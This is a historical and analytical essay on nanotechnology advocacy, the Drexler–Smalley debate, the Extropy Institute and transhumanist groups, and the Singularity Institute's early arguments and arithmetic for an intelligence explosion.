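Foresight's prizes went to research at a similarly early stage. Charles Musgrave won the first Feynman Prize in 1993 for computer modelling of a tool that would pull a hydrogen atom off a surface. Nadrian Seeman won in 1995 for building cubes and other shapes out of DNA.

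### The quarrel with *Scientific American*

Gary Stix, a staff writer at *Scientific American*, attended Foresight's conference in November 1995 and was not impressed. The standfirst of his article, *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996), says that researchers working at the scale of billionths of a metre had challenged the prophecy of global abundance. One reader complained, in a letter in the Foresight Institute's archive, that Stix had likened the people at the conference to acolytes and nanotechnology to "cargo cult" science, Richard Feynman's phrase for work that copies the outward forms of science without the substance. Feynman's son Carl wrote to the magazine to protest its use of his father's name.

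Most of what follows comes from one side's record, Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*. Ralph Merkle published a full rebuttal on the web. The magazine demanded that Foresight stop quoting the article online, and Foresight refused, citing fair use. Foresight complained throughout that its critics offered no technical argument. Three of the four letters the magazine eventually printed criticized the article. On its website a year later, the magazine praised NASA simulations of carbon nanotube gears and called molecule-sized machine parts "certainly plausible".

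Foresight treated this as a vindication, but a simulated gear has the same weakness as the drawing of the arch. The two sides were mostly arguing about different claims. Foresight was right that showing its supporters were starry-eyed did not refute their physics. But Stix's title referred to breakthroughs that had not come, and even if Merkle was right about physical law, that did not mean any had been made.

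### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), argued on technical grounds in *Scientific American* in 2001 that self-copying mechanical assemblers could never exist. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology.

His "fat fingers" argument was that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, so an assembler would need a separate manipulator for each. The manipulators are themselves made of atoms, so there would not be room for them all. His "sticky fingers" argument was that an atom would often stick to the manipulator carrying it instead of coming off in the right place. He called both problems fundamental.

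Drexler and seven colleagues replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. One reactant can sit on a fixed surface while a single arm brings up the other. The arm holds a whole molecule by one end, and the molecule's own bonds keep the rest of its atoms in place. They agreed that stickiness would spoil some reactions but denied that it would spoil all of them. Ribosomes already build proteins by positioning molecules, so neither problem can be fundamental. This reply is sound, because Smalley had claimed that such positioning was impossible, and one working counterexample refutes that.

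*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between the two men, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003. Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. The Foresight Institute seized on this as a concession, but Smalley had immediately raised a new problem. Enzymes and ribosomes only work in water, he wrote, so they cannot make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He challenged Drexler to explain any enzyme chemistry he had that worked without water.

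Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring reactants together, as random collisions do in a liquid. Keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions, and chemical groups next to the reaction site could reproduce the helpful effects of a solvent.

Smalley had overstated the importance of water. Manufacturers grow diamond films from hot gas, and many enzymes keep working in organic solvents. The following June, Drexler wrote in a letter to the same magazine that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but of none who would endorse the argument about water. The letter appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*.

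Smalley's last letter contained a better objection. When two molecules react, their atoms move along a path through a space with many dimensions. Ten atoms need thirty numbers to describe their positions, but a rigid arm controls only six, three for its position and three for its orientation. The bonds and heat determine the other twenty-four. Smalley agreed that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. Baum's feature quotes him as expecting the reactions that worked reliably to form "a very, very short list".

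Drexler answered that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer should change the conditions or choose something else to make. An illustration with the letters showed a reaction that he thought would work. A tool carries a two-carbon fragment to a strained double bond, where the fragment inserts itself. The tool then twists ninety degrees to break one of the two bonds still holding the fragment to it, and pulls away to break the other. This is a neat solution to the sticky fingers problem, but it was only a design.

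"Choose something else to make" is sensible engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise of "virtually any stable pattern", which would require a long list of reliable reactions. *Nanosystems* concentrated on diamond for a good reason. When a crystal is cut, the atoms at the surface often rearrange to use up their broken bonds, so the surface no longer matches the design. A commenter on *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, pointed out that diamond capped with hydrogen is one of the few surfaces that avoid this. The commenter also thought the book gave too little detail, even about diamond.

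The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, claimed in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since he first set out his ideas rigorously. That is fair if it means the case that physics forbids assemblers. Experiments would have to determine the length of Smalley's list, and neither Drexler nor Smalley had done them.

### From swarms to desktop factories

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined swarms of microscopic assemblers cooperating to build large objects, an idea that came naturally to someone reasoning from cells. The machine he defended in 2003, the nanofactory, was more like an ordinary factory. Fixed arms would make small parts, larger arms would join them into bigger ones, and the finished product would come out of a box about the size of a microwave oven.

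A rough calculation shows why molecular manufacturing would not need a swarm. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. An arm that places a million atoms a second places 3.6 billion in an hour, so making a kilogram in an hour would take 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms. If each arm has four million atoms, together they weigh about a gram. If each placement wasted one electronvolt, the arms would give off 2.2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. They could sit in rows inside one machine, but the difficulty is making the first 10¹⁶ of them.

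Drexler had already described nanofactories in 1992, but most people outside the field still associated him with swarms. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, tried to correct this in a June 2004 paper, "Safe exponential manufacturing". They argued that molecular manufacturing did not require free-roaming replicators, and that nanofactories would be safer and more useful. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* lists the coverage, including a BBC story headed "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'".

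The Foresight Institute says there were good engineering reasons for the new design, because later analysis had shown that microscopic replicators were far from the most efficient way to manufacture things. It also acknowledges a less technical reason, which is that grey goo had put scientists off because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. Nanofactories dealt with that worry and removed the need for every tiny machine to carry its own copying equipment. They did not add to Smalley's list, because their smallest arms would have to perform the same unproven reactions.

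### The dispute over a word

While Drexler was revising his design, the meaning of "nanotechnology" was changing as other people used the word. The Whole Earth Review (1990) reported what it meant to different researchers. Howard Craighead, who ran a national fabrication facility at Cornell, used it for making ever smaller devices with the techniques of the chip industry. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, used it for synthetic organic chemistry. Both were describing work that people already did, whereas Drexler meant a future technology of self-replicating robots.

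When the United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative around 2000, most of the money went to existing kinds of work. The initiative's broad definition of nanotechnology, part of which appears in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), did at least mention atomic-scale control. In an open letter to the president, published by Edge, Drexler said that he had introduced the term "nanotechnology" and that the long-term prospects he described had helped motivate the new spending on a "broad field" of the same name.

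Smalley was a leading advocate of that spending, and he feared that talk of runaway machines would turn the public against it. Drexler argued instead that if the technology was dangerous, the United States and its allies could not safely leave it to others.

The dispute reached Congress in 2003. An early version of the nanotechnology bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes industry representative Mark Modzelewski's explanation that there was "no interest in the legitimate scientific community" in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". The New Atlantis replied that lawmakers discussing nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of Drexler's vision, not of stain-free trousers.

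An essay from the Foresight Institute goes further and says that academic scientists got a strong, informal message to avoid any study that might lead to molecular manufacturing. The change to the bill makes this believable, at least for Washington. Such a message might also explain why so few people tried the crucial experiments. But researchers also had reason to stay away because nobody had told them which experiment to do first.

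The wider meaning of nanotechnology also made progress hard to judge, since a success in the broad field might not bring an assembler any closer. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, Jones (2011) doubted that the broad version was a new scientific field.

### The 2006 review

In both of his 2003 letters, Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. He got something close to one by accident, because Congress had ordered the National Research Council committee to assess self-assembly, in which molecules jostle into a structure by themselves. The committee quickly decided that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices, and then chose to look at the broader question of molecular manufacturing as well.

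The committee did so because self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, and errors accumulate as the number of parts grows. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of going in wrongly, a structure with 55 parts, about the number of proteins in a bacterial ribosome, comes out perfect 58 per cent of the time. A structure with 1,000 parts comes out perfect about once in 23,000 attempts. Building very complex things from molecules therefore requires some further method of control, as Drexler had been saying.

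The committee declined to say whether his own method would work. It found that his arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and it did not report that they broke any physical law. But large-scale manufacturing would require very few errors, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency, and many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also could not say which line of research would lead to such systems.

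Supporters could correctly read this as a rejection of Smalley's claim that molecular manufacturing was impossible, and sceptics could correctly read it as a refusal to endorse Drexler. The committee said that the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan, and asked for basic experiments that would advance the long-term goal. It recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations linked to the theory.

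### Looking for a path

In 1981 Drexler wrote that, given the components, "the path seems clear". By 2005 the Foresight Institute acknowledged that the lack of a clear path from current research to advanced nanotechnology was a major challenge for advocates, and a major reason why few people took the social questions seriously. Such a path was part of the feasibility premise, and exploratory engineering could not supply it.

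After becoming the Foresight Nanotech Institute in 2005, the group showed more interest in the broad field now known by its term, "nanotechnology". For several years it sent out a weekly digest on how near-term nanotechnology might help with clean water, energy, health and farming.

Between 2005 and 2007 it also worked on a technology roadmap with Battelle, a research organisation that helps to run several American national laboratories. The Waitt Family Foundation was the main sponsor. Several dozen people took part, and three of the national laboratories hosted their meetings. The roadmap, *Productive Nanosystems*, came out in October 2007 and ran to 198 pages, with another 210 pages of working papers.

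The plan begins with DNA and proteins, which would form self-assembling frameworks to hold other components in place. These would become the first artificial systems able to build things with atomic precision. Later generations would move from chains of molecules to sheets and solid blocks, from self-assembly to mechanical construction, and from microscopic systems to desktop factories.

The roadmap followed the same general path proposed in 1981. It gave specialists far more detail about the early stages, but after twenty-six years researchers were still at the beginning. It did answer the committee's request for a research plan, though the people who produced it lacked the money to carry it out.

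### The technology in 2026

Drexler's forecast has held up best in protein design. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold, an artificial intelligence system that predicts how proteins fold. As Drexler had argued, researchers could design proteins before they could predict folding well, but design became much more reliable once prediction was good. Protein design is only the first stage of his path, and nobody has used a designed protein to build the dry machines that were supposed to come next.

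Chemists have also made molecules with moving parts. Fraser Stoddart, who won a Feynman Prize from Foresight in 2007, shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. These molecules show that people can build mechanical devices on this scale, but not that the devices can build anything as complex as themselves.

Progress in placing atoms on surfaces has been slower to reach industry. In 2006 the National Research Council committee noted that chip factories were working at 90 nanometres. It calculated that if the smallest feature kept halving about every five years, industry would reach the scale of atoms in about forty years, or around 2046. Halfway through that period, the features on the most advanced chips are still many atoms wide, even though the chips are labelled "2-nanometre". Microscope tips can work at a finer scale, but only on a very small area at a time.

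In its fortieth-anniversary account of the 1989 conference, the Foresight Institute says that the world has caught up with the "first leg" of Drexler's vision, citing molecular machines and nanoscale electronics. This is generous, because nobody has built anything close to an assembler. The institute accepts that self-reproducing systems, the "second leg", are still a frontier. In 1996 it set up a Feynman Grand Prize of $250,000 for a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device, which was still unclaimed when the institute wrote its history in 2017.

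Drexler's original forecast of ten to fifty years runs until 2036, so it has not yet failed. The popular 1991 book he co-wrote was less definite. Its chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, which the Foresight Institute has put online, calls the timetable unpredictable and asks whether the technology will take ten years, fifty or a hundred. It says the answer depends on which goals researchers decide to pursue.

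## The Extropy Institute and the view that no single technology was decisive

If assemblers had been proved impossible, Foresight would have lost its reason to exist, but the Extropy Institute would still have had many other technologies to rely on. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) named fifteen developments that he expected to speed up the transformation of human life, including genetic engineering, neuroscience, virtual reality and migration off the planet. Artificial intelligence is tenth on the list and molecular nanotechnology is last. The order may mean nothing, but More probably wouldn't have written the list that way if he had thought one item decisive.

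More started from a set of values and asked which technologies would serve them. In a later essay, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he conceded that transhumanism still depends on "very general expectations about continued technological advance", though not on any particular prediction.

### How the principles changed

The first version of More's principles came out in 1990, in the sixth issue of *Extropy*, the magazine he and Tom Bell had started in 1988. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the Extropians' mailing list in August 1991, later went back to its early messages. In *Re: The Extropian Principles* (Finney, 1996), he reported that at the time of those messages the principles had included "Cooperative Diversity" but neither "Intelligent Technology" nor "Spontaneous Order". He was probably describing the 1990 text or something close to it, since the Lifeboat Foundation's online copy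 of version 2.01 is dated 7 August 1992.

If so, none of the group's first principles were about technology or markets. But the previous issue had already included political articles called "Deep Anarchy" and "Our Enemy, 'The State'", according to the index in Reboil's *Extropy*.

By the mid-1990s there were five principles, with initials that spelled "BEST DO IT SO". More later renamed three of them and added two.

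| 1995 (version 2.6) | 1998 (version 3.0) | 2003 (version 3.11) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Perpetual Progress |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Practical Optimism |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Open Society: Information and Democracy |
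| | Self-Direction | Self-Direction |
| | Rational Thinking | Rational Thinking |

The 1995 text was openly libertarian. More wrote that society was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of independent agents whose plans the market would coordinate. In 1998 he wrote that people could pursue extropian goals in many kinds of open society, and that extropians did not treat any particular economic structure as an end in itself. "Market-mediated environmentalism" became "non-coercive environmentalism". In the 2003 version, which the former Extropy Institute director José Luis Cordeiro reprints in short form in *The Principles of Extropy*, one principle has "Democracy" in its title.

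He also removed specific expectations. The 1995 text mentioned a coming Singularity, which "some of us" expected, as well as "biostasis" (preserving the dead for later revival) and "uploading" (moving a mind into a computer). The matching passages of 1998 replace these with a statement that the document does not specify particular "beliefs, technologies, or conclusions". The institute therefore professed neutrality about technology at least five years before the 2003 wording, but the 1995 version has no such statement.

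One member, Elaine Walker, hated the result. She had been chanting the old principles for years, and in *v2.5 vs v3.0* (Walker, 2000) she compared two versions side by side for the mailing list. "PRACTICAL optimism is not going to get us into space," she wrote. She also complained that Spontaneous Order had been expanded into three dull principles. She was only partly right about that, because much of the text under Rational Thinking and Self-Direction came from the old Self-Transformation. But she was right about the tone, since Extropians had once "shunned" blind faith and now adopted something else "in place of" it.

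### Death as an engineering problem

In every version from 1995 on, More wanted to remove "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits", as if these were all the same sort of obstacle. Some contributors went further. *extropy magazine review*, a reader's survey of the magazine, describes an article on "arch-anarchy", the view that people should seek to void all limits on their freedom.

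The argument about biology is that evolution built the human body without foresight, so the body has faults, such as ageing, that a designer could correct. More calls the body a marvellous yet flawed piece of engineering. Minds are physical too, and More reports that most transhumanists are functionalists, who think that a belief or memory is defined by the role it plays in a person's thinking and behaviour. On this view, the same mind might continue if artificial parts that played the same roles gradually replaced someone's neurons. Only the most radical plans, such as mind uploading, need this theory, so someone who thinks that an uploaded mind would be a different person can still want a cure for ageing.

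On this view, technologies with little else in common served the same end. *Extropy* printed articles on exercise and melatonin, and a long interview with Roy Walford, a researcher on ageing, for readers who wanted to live longer using what was already available. Cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures from the point of death, was the fallback. Max More called it an interim measure, and Cordeiro credits him with starting the cryonics movement in England. Molecular machines might one day repair the preserved cells, or a computer might run a copy of the mind. More also expected people to merge with artificial intelligence.

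The Extropians' methods for escaping death depended on one another. Repairing a preserved brain cell by cell, or reading its structure closely enough to copy it, would probably take something like Drexler's machines. Nanotechnology therefore mattered more to their hopes than its place at the bottom of More's list suggests. This dependence also made having several methods less of a safeguard. If four independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, but that chance falls when the methods rely on the same technology.

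### Many technologies, and members who preferred one

*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, gives a few examples of what members favoured: space development, cryonics, life extension, artificial intelligence, "smart drugs", and memetics, the study of how ideas spread. Articles in *Extropy* often combined several such fields.

Michael Price's *Traversable Wormholes*, in the eleventh issue, is an extreme case. Price assumed that full nanotechnology, AI and uploading would all arrive before travel to the stars, and that uploaded minds might then think a million times faster than people do. He thought that people would not routinely make journeys of more than a couple of years. An uploaded mind would experience two years in 63 seconds. Light covers less than half the distance to Venus at its closest in that time, so a civilisation of such minds could not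 stay united across even one solar system.

Price proposed to connect it with wormholes, tunnels between distant regions of space. The first kind physicists studied would pinch off before anything could get through, but in the 1980s some physicists began to work out what could hold one open. Wormholes would also address the limits on growth. A population that grows exponentially soon runs out of ordinary space, because the volume of a sphere grows only as the cube of its radius. He suggested adding artificial "basement universes", linked by wormholes, whose total volume would grow exponentially with distance.

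The same issue included a less exotic reply to *The Limits to Growth*, by the economist Julian Simon. He held that resources had become more available over time because people kept finding new ones and better ways to use them. O'Neill's escape from the limits depended on space colonies and Drexler's on assemblers, but Simon's argument did not depend on any particular invention. It therefore suited a group that had not committed to one. However, the argument extrapolates from the past and offers no way to predict what the next invention will be.

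Several contributors did favour a particular technology. Hall wrote six pieces for the magazine, five of them about nanotechnology, long before he became president of Foresight. Drexler and Merkle also wrote for it. Yudkowsky, who would commit the Singularity Institute to AI a year later, told the mailing list in *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that the company Zyvex should conquer the world as soon as it had nanotechnology, so that nobody else could get it.

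People who believed that one technology would decide everything could still accept More's principles, since that belief is compatible with valuing reason and self-improvement. The Extropy Institute didn't depend on the belief, which made its position hard to refute but also left it with little to do. Foresight could use Drexler's premises to decide which experiments to encourage and which dangers to study, whereas More's principles gave no basis for choosing between funding research on ageing and funding protein design. The Extropy Institute mostly ran a magazine, a mailing list and conferences.

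### Order without a planner

The Extropians argued, largely following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that markets make use of knowledge scattered among many people. When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and builders on another continent switch to plastic pipes without hearing of the flood. No planner could collect everything those builders know about pipes. In 1995 More wrote that price signals "embody more information than any person or organization could ever gather".

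Contributors to *Extropy* applied the idea beyond goods. Bell wrote about privately produced law, Finney about electronic cash, and Nick Szabo about "smart contracts", agreements that software would carry out. Robin Hanson proposed "idea futures", a market for bets on disputed questions. For example, a ticket might pay one dollar if somebody builds an assembler by 2015. A price of 20 cents would imply a chance of roughly 20 per cent, and anyone who has better information could make money by trading, which would move the price.

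Finney saw a problem with the term "spontaneous order". He argued that everything that happens without a miracle is in some sense spontaneous, so governments might be examples of it too. Someone replied on the list that markets have ordering rules, such as private property and prices, while powerful governments grew out of accidents, brutality and false beliefs. The distinction is useful, but private property can order a market only if something stops people from seizing it.

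Replicators would make that problem much worse, since whoever had them could build weapons faster than any private police force could react. Most people would turn to government, but Keith Henson, the L5 founder who also wrote for *Extropy*, had little faith in that. He argued in *They Haven't Got a Clue* that governments are no more intelligent than the politicians and officials who make their decisions.

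*Nanotechnology Glossary N* (2008) credits the software designer Mark Miller with the word "nanarchy", meaning automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots without human control. Judging from an AI-generated abstract, the eleventh issue of More's *Extropy* presented the scheme, probably in its interview with Miller. Independent machines would enforce non-aggression, the libertarian rule that nobody may be the first to use force, and would prevent wars while civilisation expanded rapidly. In *Re: goo hue* (Sandberg, 1997), the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg called such protective machines "blue goo" and noted that they might also police people.

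Nanarchy appeals to libertarians because nobody would be in charge. The machines would not tax or censor, and no faction could win control of them by vote. Max More had told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that he wanted "a system without people in the middle", and nanarchy would extend this idea from the economy to the police.

The twelfth issue of *Extropy* included a forum on nanarchy, with contributions from Drexler, Hanson, Finney and Szabo. A serious flaw in the proposal is that nobody could correct a mistake in the rule once the machines had spread, because any means of correcting the system could also be used to capture it. Somebody would have to write the rule beforehand, and it would have to cover hard cases, such as whether pollution or a dangerous experiment counts as aggression. Nanarchy also conflicts with More's principles, which reject central control by experts and call for institutions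 that stay open to improvement, because a few experts would write a law that could never be changed.

### The World Transhumanist Association

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), they wanted an organisation for transhumanists of every political persuasion. They also wanted a more mature and academically respectable movement, free of the cultishness that some critics had seen in its earlier gatherings.

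The short Transhumanist Declaration of that year predicts that technology will change humanity radically, and describes it as feasible to redesign parts of the human condition, including ageing, the limits of intellect, suffering and confinement to the Earth. It claims a moral right for people to use technology to extend their own abilities. It also calls for research into the long-term consequences and for a society able to carry out responsible decisions, wording that social democrats and libertarians could accept equally easily. The declaration does not mention markets and disclaims support for any party or political platform. It extends moral concern to all sentient beings, including animals and artificial minds.

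The association therefore agreed with the Extropy Institute that no single technology was decisive, and differed from it mainly in politics and manner. The split was not bitter. More helped draft the declaration, and he thanked Bostrom for comments on the 1998 version of More's own principles. That version had already dropped most of the free-market language, so the 1995 principles gave a stronger political reason for a separate organisation than the 1998 ones did.

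The movement's membership also changed. More recalls that many transhumanists, perhaps most, were broadly libertarian through the 1990s, and that liberal democrats, some of whom called themselves "technoprogressives", later became just as prominent. One of them, James Hughes, ran the association for several years in the 2000s. He argued that democratic governments should regulate the new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone.

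### The Proactionary Principle

More drew up the Proactionary Principle in 2004, after the Extropy Institute's online Vital Progress Summit, and meant it to replace the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires people to guard against a possible harm before science has established it, and requires innovators to show that what they introduce is safe. More objected that this counts the harm done by acting but ignores the harm done by waiting. If a regulator holds back a good drug for five years, patients die whom the drug would have saved, even though nobody can identify them.

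His principle starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. Under this principle, decision-makers should rely on science rather than public alarm. They should consider the drawbacks of a restriction, including lost benefits, and keep it in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm it is meant to prevent.

If Foresight's premises were right, a rule like Max More's would hardly be needed, since almost nothing could prevent the development of assemblers. He did not think progress was inevitable, and his principle makes sense only if restrictions can be effective enough to do damage.

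Bostrom had stated the main objection in 2002, two years before the principle existed, in a paper on existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it. He argued that trial and error is useless against such risks because there would be no chance to learn from the error. More replies that the principle requires people to weigh the size of a harm as well as its likelihood, and to treat irreversible harms as more urgent than temporary ones, so it does not license them to try anything they like. In his later essay, More adds that dwelling on catastrophes can make them seem inevitable, and that even the transhumanists who worry most about risk think attempts to block technology would increase it.

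This reply answers the charge of recklessness but does not change who bears the burden of proof. In 1986 nobody could estimate the probability of grey goo, so no restriction could be set in proportion to it. The first convincing evidence that replicators are dangerous might be an accident with them.

### The end of the institute

The Extropy Institute's board closed it in 2006, saying that its mission was "essentially completed". Foresight could not have called its mission complete without an assembler, nor could the Singularity Institute without a Friendly AI. The Extropy Institute had set out to offer people values for thinking about new technologies, and by 2006 others were doing that too. Max More writes that far more people had come to accept AI, advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology as plausible.

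The board's reason is believable, but the World Transhumanist Association had probably also made the institute redundant. By 2003 the two groups' statements of principle were similar, and a small movement had little need for both groups. The association became the movement's central organisation and changed its name to Humanity+ in 2008. Natasha Vita-More, the Extropy Institute's last president, later chaired it, according to Cordeiro. The Extropians' mailing list continued after the institute closed.

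## The Singularity Institute's argument for self-improving AI

Yudkowsky spent years on the Extropians' mailing list, but he did not share the Extropy Institute's neutrality about technology, because he thought one invention would produce all the others. He reasoned that people had invented writing, vaccines and rockets by thinking, so a machine that thought better could invent whatever was left, including assemblers and a better version of itself. Drexler had argued that everything depends on how well people can arrange atoms, but the founders of the Singularity Institute thought it depended on intelligence, because somebody has to work out the arrangement.

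### Good's last invention

The argument predates all of the groups. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

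The first inference is sound, because a machine that surpasses people at everything must also surpass them at designing machines. But the explosion does not follow from it. Suppose the first machine designs a second that is 10 per cent more capable, the second designs a third that is 5 per cent more capable than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the one before, but none is more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first.

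Whether an intelligence explosion occurs therefore depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the return on "cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to *k* new ones on average. If *k* had been below 1, the reaction would have died out. Fermi's *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. In a nuclear explosion, *k* might be around 2.3. The intelligence of a self-improving AI could likewise level off, grow steadily as the world economy does, or grow explosively.

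Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that gains in intelligence need not become drastically harder. But in a footnote he called this version of the evidence "incredibly oversimplified", and he presented the size of the returns as an open problem. The institute's founders had started work thirteen years earlier on the assumption that the returns were high, before anyone had a good way to estimate them.

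### A date for the Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the name "Singularity". In a 1993 essay, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He thought it was probably foolish to expect a machine to be as intelligent as a person before hardware was as powerful as a human brain, though he allowed for the "far-fetched possibility" that a weaker machine could run a slower mind. If hardware was the main obstacle, anyone could estimate when such a machine would be possible by comparing the power of computers with that of the brain.

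Yudkowsky did so in November 1996, when he was seventeen, in an email to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and current computers at 10¹², which was about the speed of the fastest supercomputer in the world. He assumed that the speed of computers doubled every eighteen months. The rest is arithmetic:

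- Computers had to become 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹² = 100,000 times as fast.
- That takes log₂ 100,000 = 16.6, or about 17, doublings.
- At eighteen months each, 16.6 doublings take 25 years, so computers would match the brain in late 2021.

He dated the Singularity to "approximately 2025". The gap is almost exactly the three years he allowed between when computers match human researchers and when computing power "goes to infinity".

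The hardware forecast was fairly accurate. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2018, three years ahead of this schedule, but it did not begin improving itself. The estimate for the brain was much less certain, because nobody knew how many operations a second would match a brain's computing power. An error of a factor of 1,000 in either direction would move the date by fifteen years.

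### Three years to infinity

The last three years of the estimate come from a variation on Moore's law. Suppose that human researchers take eighteen months to double the speed of computers. Once computers match those researchers, AIs take over the work, and after eighteen months they have computers twice as fast to run on. They now think twice as fast, so they finish the next eighteen months' work in nine months of calendar time, and the next in four and a half:

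1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 1.5 ÷ (1 − ½) = 3 years

The series has infinitely many terms, so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. The eleventh would take less than thirteen hours, and in that time the AIs would have to design, manufacture and install new chips. If manufacturing takes three of the first eighteen months and cannot be sped up, the doubling time never falls below three months. Computer speeds would then grow extremely quickly, by up to sixteen times a year, but would remain finite.

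Robin Hanson had already raised another problem on the Extropians' list. He suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. On 16 November, twelve days before the email, Yudkowsky replied with a version of the series that used two-year doublings. He wrote that recursive Moore's law would outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up".

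Yudkowsky's series assumes that each doubling of computer speed takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as much thought as the one before, AIs that think twice as fast each time will finish it in three-quarters of the time, and the whole series will take six years instead of three. If each doubling takes twice as much thought, the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and computers continue to double in speed every eighteen months. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows down.

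The next day Hanson answered that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the doubling in "subjective" years needed an argument. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, denied that ordinary computers were still improving so steadily. He wrote that memory was hardly getting faster and that chip makers would soon reach the limits of their methods.

Yudkowsky did not defend the series for long. Even in the email he called his arguments "totally implausible", and in September 1998 he told the list that recursive Moore's law was only an illustration of positive feedback. He conceded that nothing justified endless doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He later wrote on his website that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". It would therefore be unfair to treat the series as the institute's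 case. He kept the claim that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. That is true, but it is consistent with progress either speeding up or slowing down.

In the 1998 message, Yudkowsky also wrote that he believed the Singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it". With hardware equal to a brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he expected to build a transhuman intelligence within five years, with the Singularity following between an hour and a year later. For change that fast, the AI would need a way to remake the physical world, and Yudkowsky relied on Drexler's assurance that molecular machines could do it. The institute put intelligence first, but its founder's expectation of sudden change depended partly on Foresight's premise that assemblers were possible.

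### A thousand times less hardware

In January 2001, six months after the institute was founded, a member of the list noticed that Yudkowsky's predicted date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late.

One of his reasons was that he had cut his estimate of the necessary hardware by "three or four orders of magnitude", which brings 10¹⁷ operations a second down to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. Neurons work at only about 200 steps a second, so a brain has to do many things at once. He argued that a spreadsheet would also need enormous parallel power if it ran on a 200-hertz chip, although the task is easy. Computer chips of the time managed hundreds of millions of steps a second, and a machine that fast could do the same thinking as a brain with far fewer operations.

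The effect on the 1996 calculation is large:

| Operations a second needed | Doublings from 10¹² | Computers match the brain | Three years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁷ (1996 estimate) | 16.6 | Late 2021 | Late 2024 |
| 10¹⁴ (cut by 1,000) | 6.6 | Late 2006 | Late 2009 |
| 10¹³ (cut by 10,000) | 3.3 | Late 2001 | Late 2004 |

By the lowest figure, the fastest computers were less than a year from matching the brain when he wrote. Even the higher of the two reduced figures puts the Singularity in late 2009, and most of his range of 2008 to 2020 is later than that. This suggests that he was no longer waiting for hardware. The remaining task was to write the program, and his first reason for the new date was that he had worked out how to do that himself, on a "Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers wired together.

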